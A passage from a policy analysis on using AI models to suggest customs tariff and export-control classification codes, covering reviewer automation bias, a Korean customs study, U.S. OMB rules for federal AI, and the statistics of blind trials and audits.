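which is less than $T$ only if $C < aT$. If checking takes as long as classifying, as IAPS assumes, the system wastes time however accurate it is. But it doesn't have to be much quicker. Suppose an item takes 30 minutes to classify. Zhang and colleagues' system had the answer key's six-digit code among its three suggestions for 78.3% of listings, so it would save time if checking all three took less than about 23 minutes.

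Checking is quickest when the system has found the decisive rule. A broker who is given the definition of "primary forms" can reject 3907.70 for the filament almost immediately, but has to find that definition first if the system cites only the subheading's text. Similarly, an engineer with the right datasheet can recalculate a chip's performance in a few minutes.

IAPS's premise is most convincing for EAR99, because a reviewer has to repeat most of the search to confirm that no entry on the Commerce Control List covers an item. The candidate ECCNs that PNNL's tool lists could shorten the work when one of them fits, but they can't show that no other ECCN fits.

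Companies can also save time by checking only some of their codes. Grainger describes compliance managers who examine the most important products closely, accept small risks on the rest and often use software for those. Some errors go unseen, so this approach can't meet a standard of zero errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, filing the 600 codes with the highest confidence without review let through 30 errors. BIS also has less scope for this approach, because the items that still need classifying tend to be rare or ambiguous.

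### The Korean study

The strongest evidence that suggestions can save time comes from customs officers. In *Explainable Product Classification for Customs*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) worked with the Korea Customs Service on a model that suggests six-digit codes and supplies a document explaining them. They evaluated it on 5,000 cases recently submitted for official classification. On 925 difficult subheadings, the right code was among the first three suggestions 93.9% of the time.

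The model is based on Sentence-BERT, an older kind of language model that converts text into lists of numbers so a program can compare meanings. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses past rulings as its explanations. An officer can therefore compare the new product with one customs has already classified, instead of evaluating an argument a model generated.

Lee and colleagues also ran a study with 32 customs experts and concluded that the suggestions and explanations can substantially reduce the time and effort of a classification review. This finding contradicts IAPS's premise, at least for tariff codes. By the formula above, a system with 93.9% top-3 accuracy would save time on a 30-minute item if checking took less than about 28 minutes.

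The result may not carry over to export control. A tariff officer must assign a code, so a good shortlist usually contains the answer, but an export control officer often has to establish that no entry applies. The 93.9% also counts cases where the correct code was only the second or third suggestion, so it can't justify filing the first one automatically.

IBS's project page, *Explainable Product Classification Model*, quotes officers who used the model. One wrote that it "gave suggestions that I could have missed", which is a benefit beyond speed. Another said it helped them make quick decisions, which could mean that they found the right evidence sooner or that they accepted the suggestion with less thought. A third recommended it for training new staff, who are the least able to recognise a wrong suggestion.

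### Reviewers who accept wrong suggestions

People who check a machine's work sometimes accept an answer they would not have chosen themselves, a tendency known as automation bias. Grainger's example of "The software told us" suggests that this happens in customs, but the evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how often.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. If a system is right with probability $a$, and the reviewer catches a share $d$ of its errors without changing any correct codes, the final error rate is

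$$(1-a)(1-d).$$

Suppose a broker working alone gets 5% of codes wrong. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the broker would have to catch three-quarters of its errors to match that rate. If the broker caught only half, the work might go faster, but the final error rate would be 10%.

A more accurate system depends less on a vigilant reviewer, but the reviewer may also pay less attention. If a system is 98% accurate, a reviewer who catches half the errors cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%. But that reviewer sees only one wrong code in 50, and may get used to approving everything.

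An ordinary trial may contain too few errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. An officer who used the Korean model on 20 randomly chosen cases would expect all three suggestions to be wrong in about one of them. A better test mixes suggestions known to be wrong with the real ones, without telling the reviewer which they are. If reviewers caught 45 out of 60 such errors, the 95% range for their detection rate would be roughly 64% to 86%. The planted codes must be plausible, such as 3907.70 for the filament, and someone has to remove them before filing.

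Another safeguard is to have the reviewer write down a heading before seeing the model's answer. This loses most of the time saved by using the model, so a company might reserve it for a random sample or for the items where an error would cost the most.

### Tools at customs agencies

Several customs agencies have tried software that suggests codes. The WCO introduced a demonstration tool that works from commercial descriptions (*How Artificial Intelligence (AI) can help Customs in automating HS Classification*, 2022). The State Customs Service of Ukraine invited its officers to try a WCO platform that opened in April 2022 (*Artificial intelligence helps to classify goods*). Cambodia's customs authority unveiled its own open-source tool in 2023 (WCO, *Cambodian Customs Unveils AI HS Algorithm*, 2023).

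These announcements show that agencies were interested in the tools but don't establish how accurate the tools were. In Judy's 2024 test, a WCO prototype got only 13 of about 100 six-digit codes right. The platform offered to Ukrainian officers bases its suggestions partly on how customs cleared similar goods in previous years. If importers often declared a product under the wrong code and customs accepted it, the platform would learn to recommend that code.

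Grainger reports that some agencies also use classification software to find declarations worth investigating. A false alarm then takes some of an officer's time but doesn't change the duty the importer owes unless the officer agrees with it. This is a safer use for an imperfect model than assigning codes, as long as officers don't treat the absence of a warning as proof that a code is right.

### Rules for American agencies

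Federal agencies that use AI for classification must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 under the number M-25-21. The memorandum does not apply to private importers, exporters or brokers.

The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for adjudicating or enforcing trade restrictions or export controls. AI can still be high-impact if a person approves each decision. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

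IAPS therefore treats export classification as high-impact. Tariff classification is less clear. A code that triggers a trade restriction seems to fall within the presumption, but the agency might have to apply the general definition to a code that only sets the ordinary duty.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, let affected people appeal and collect feedback where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

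A pilot programme is exempt under four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

IAPS recommends that BIS use this exemption to test models on classification. It suggests using ChatGPT Enterprise, which meets a federal security standard that IAPS considers suitable for licence information. IAPS used Claude Opus 4.8 in its own trial, so BIS would have to measure the accuracy of whatever model it chose.

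BIS may not need the exemption for the first stage. If officers classify every item without seeing the model's answers, no decision is based on those answers, so the use would not seem to meet the definition of high-impact. BIS would still have to report the use, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list their uses of AI even before deployment.

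The memorandum appears to have remained in force through at least mid-2026. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted, and IAPS relied on it in a brief written after 14 July 2026. The memorandum replaced an earlier one, M-24-10, and a later one could replace it, so an agency should check the current rules before beginning a pilot.

### A blind trial before approval

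A company or agency can use a similar trial to decide whether to let a model assign codes without review. It should draw a random sample of the products it handles and give the model the same documents its staff receive. A specialist and the model then classify each product without seeing each other's answers. Staff continue to file only the specialist's codes, so the trial creates no new legal risk.

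When the model's code differs from the first specialist's, a second specialist should decide between them without knowing which came from the model. This step is essential because the first specialist's errors would otherwise be counted as the model's. If the first specialist misclassifies 2% of 300 products, even a perfect model's codes will differ from the specialist's on about six of them.

The second specialist should also classify a random sample of the products on which the codes agree, since both codes may be wrong. The audit of the HSCodeComp answer key left out such cases, so it could only raise the system's score. If the second specialist can't determine a product's code from the rules, the company should count that product separately and consider asking for an official ruling.

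The company should set its error limits before the trial, according to the consequences of each kind of error. The limits below are only illustrations:

| Worst likely consequence | Example | Error limit | Random items needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate trade statistics | Wrong final digits, same duty | 5% | About 60 |
| Wrong duty | Filament declared as racket strings | 1% | About 300 |
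| Unlicensed export | Advanced chip labelled EAR99 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. If a system's true error rate is $p$, its chance of classifying $n$ random items without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A perfect score on 300 items gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%, and a perfect score on 3,000 lowers that limit to about 0.1%.

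A perfect score is a demanding requirement, though. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the 1% limit, would still fail the 300-item test about 26% of the time. A larger test can allow for a few errors:

| Errors allowed | Items needed for a limit of 1% | Items needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

With 630 items and two errors allowed, the same system would pass about 97% of the time. The company has to choose the number of items in advance. If it adds more items whenever the system makes a mistake, the system gets extra chances to pass and the 95% no longer holds.

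The items must also be different products, because 300 shipments of one T-shirt test only one classification. If the model will file only its most confident codes, the sample should come from those codes, because the error rate across all products would be misleading. For the export limit, all 3,000 items must be controlled, because an ordinary random sample would contain few controlled items.

Few exporters have 3,000 different controlled items to test a model on, so most could not show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. A company that can't test whether a model meets the error limit for a category should keep a person reviewing that category. The review would cover any item the model labels EAR99 that could plausibly be controlled, and any product whose alternative codes have very different duties. If a fact needed to decide the code is missing, the company should get it from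 the supplier before anyone reviews the code.

### Checks after approval

A model that passes the trial can later become less accurate, for instance if the company starts importing new kinds of goods. Random audits can detect this. Suppose a company files 1,000 codes a month without review and has a specialist reclassify 50 of them. If the error rate has risen to 5%, the audit has a 92% chance of finding at least one error in the first month. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 39%, so the company should combine several months of results. When an audit finds an error, the company should look for other shipments with the same code and consider disclosing the mistake to customs.

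Changes to the law also require new tests. After a small amendment, retesting the products in the affected headings may be enough. The 2028 edition of the Harmonized System will require a much broader review, including codes that were right for years. Grainger's list of shortcuts also includes "We used this code last time."

The company needs to test a new version of the model even if the tariff stays the same. It can reuse the old trial items with little work, because it already has the answers. But if the developers have used those items to improve the system, the company needs a fresh sample. Changes to the instructions, the search program or the confidence threshold can affect accuracy as much as a new model can, so a vendor's contract should require notice of all of them.

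For each code, the company should keep the product documents, the edition of the tariff or control list, the model version, the suggested codes and the legal text the decision is based on. It should also record who approved the code and what that person changed. These records let an auditor trace an error to its cause and would help an importer show that it used reasonable care.

Some items will remain doubtful after a specialist has reviewed all the facts. Grainger notes that prudent businesses apply for binding rulings on such goods, although preparing an application takes time and effort. Exporters can ask BIS, and chemical companies can ask the DEA. The company should send the authority the full product details, including any that favour a less convenient classification, because a ruling on an inaccurate description may not protect the actual product. It should also record when the ruling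 expires, usually after three years in the European Union, and check that the authority has not revoked it before then.
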